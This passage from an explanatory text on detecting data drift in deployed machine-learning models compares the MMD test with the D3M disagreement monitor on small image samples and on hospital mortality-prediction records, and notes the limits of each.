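With samples of 20 or 50 photographs, MMD did no better than chance, although the model had become less accurate on them. Results from samples this small are weak evidence of how MMD performs with thousands of records, especially when part of the data must be used to learn the kernel. D3M's rates on the heart patients had a standard deviation of up to 33 points between runs.

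In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues also study a natural change over time. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to the records from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They report that the monitors they compared with D3M, most of which look for any shift in the data, raised more. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, performance dropped clearly and all the monitors detected it.

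D3M uses only the records and the model's predictions, and its guarantees rest on assumptions about how the outcomes relate to the records. Like a test on the records alone, it cannot detect real drift, because all versions of the model agree as much as before.
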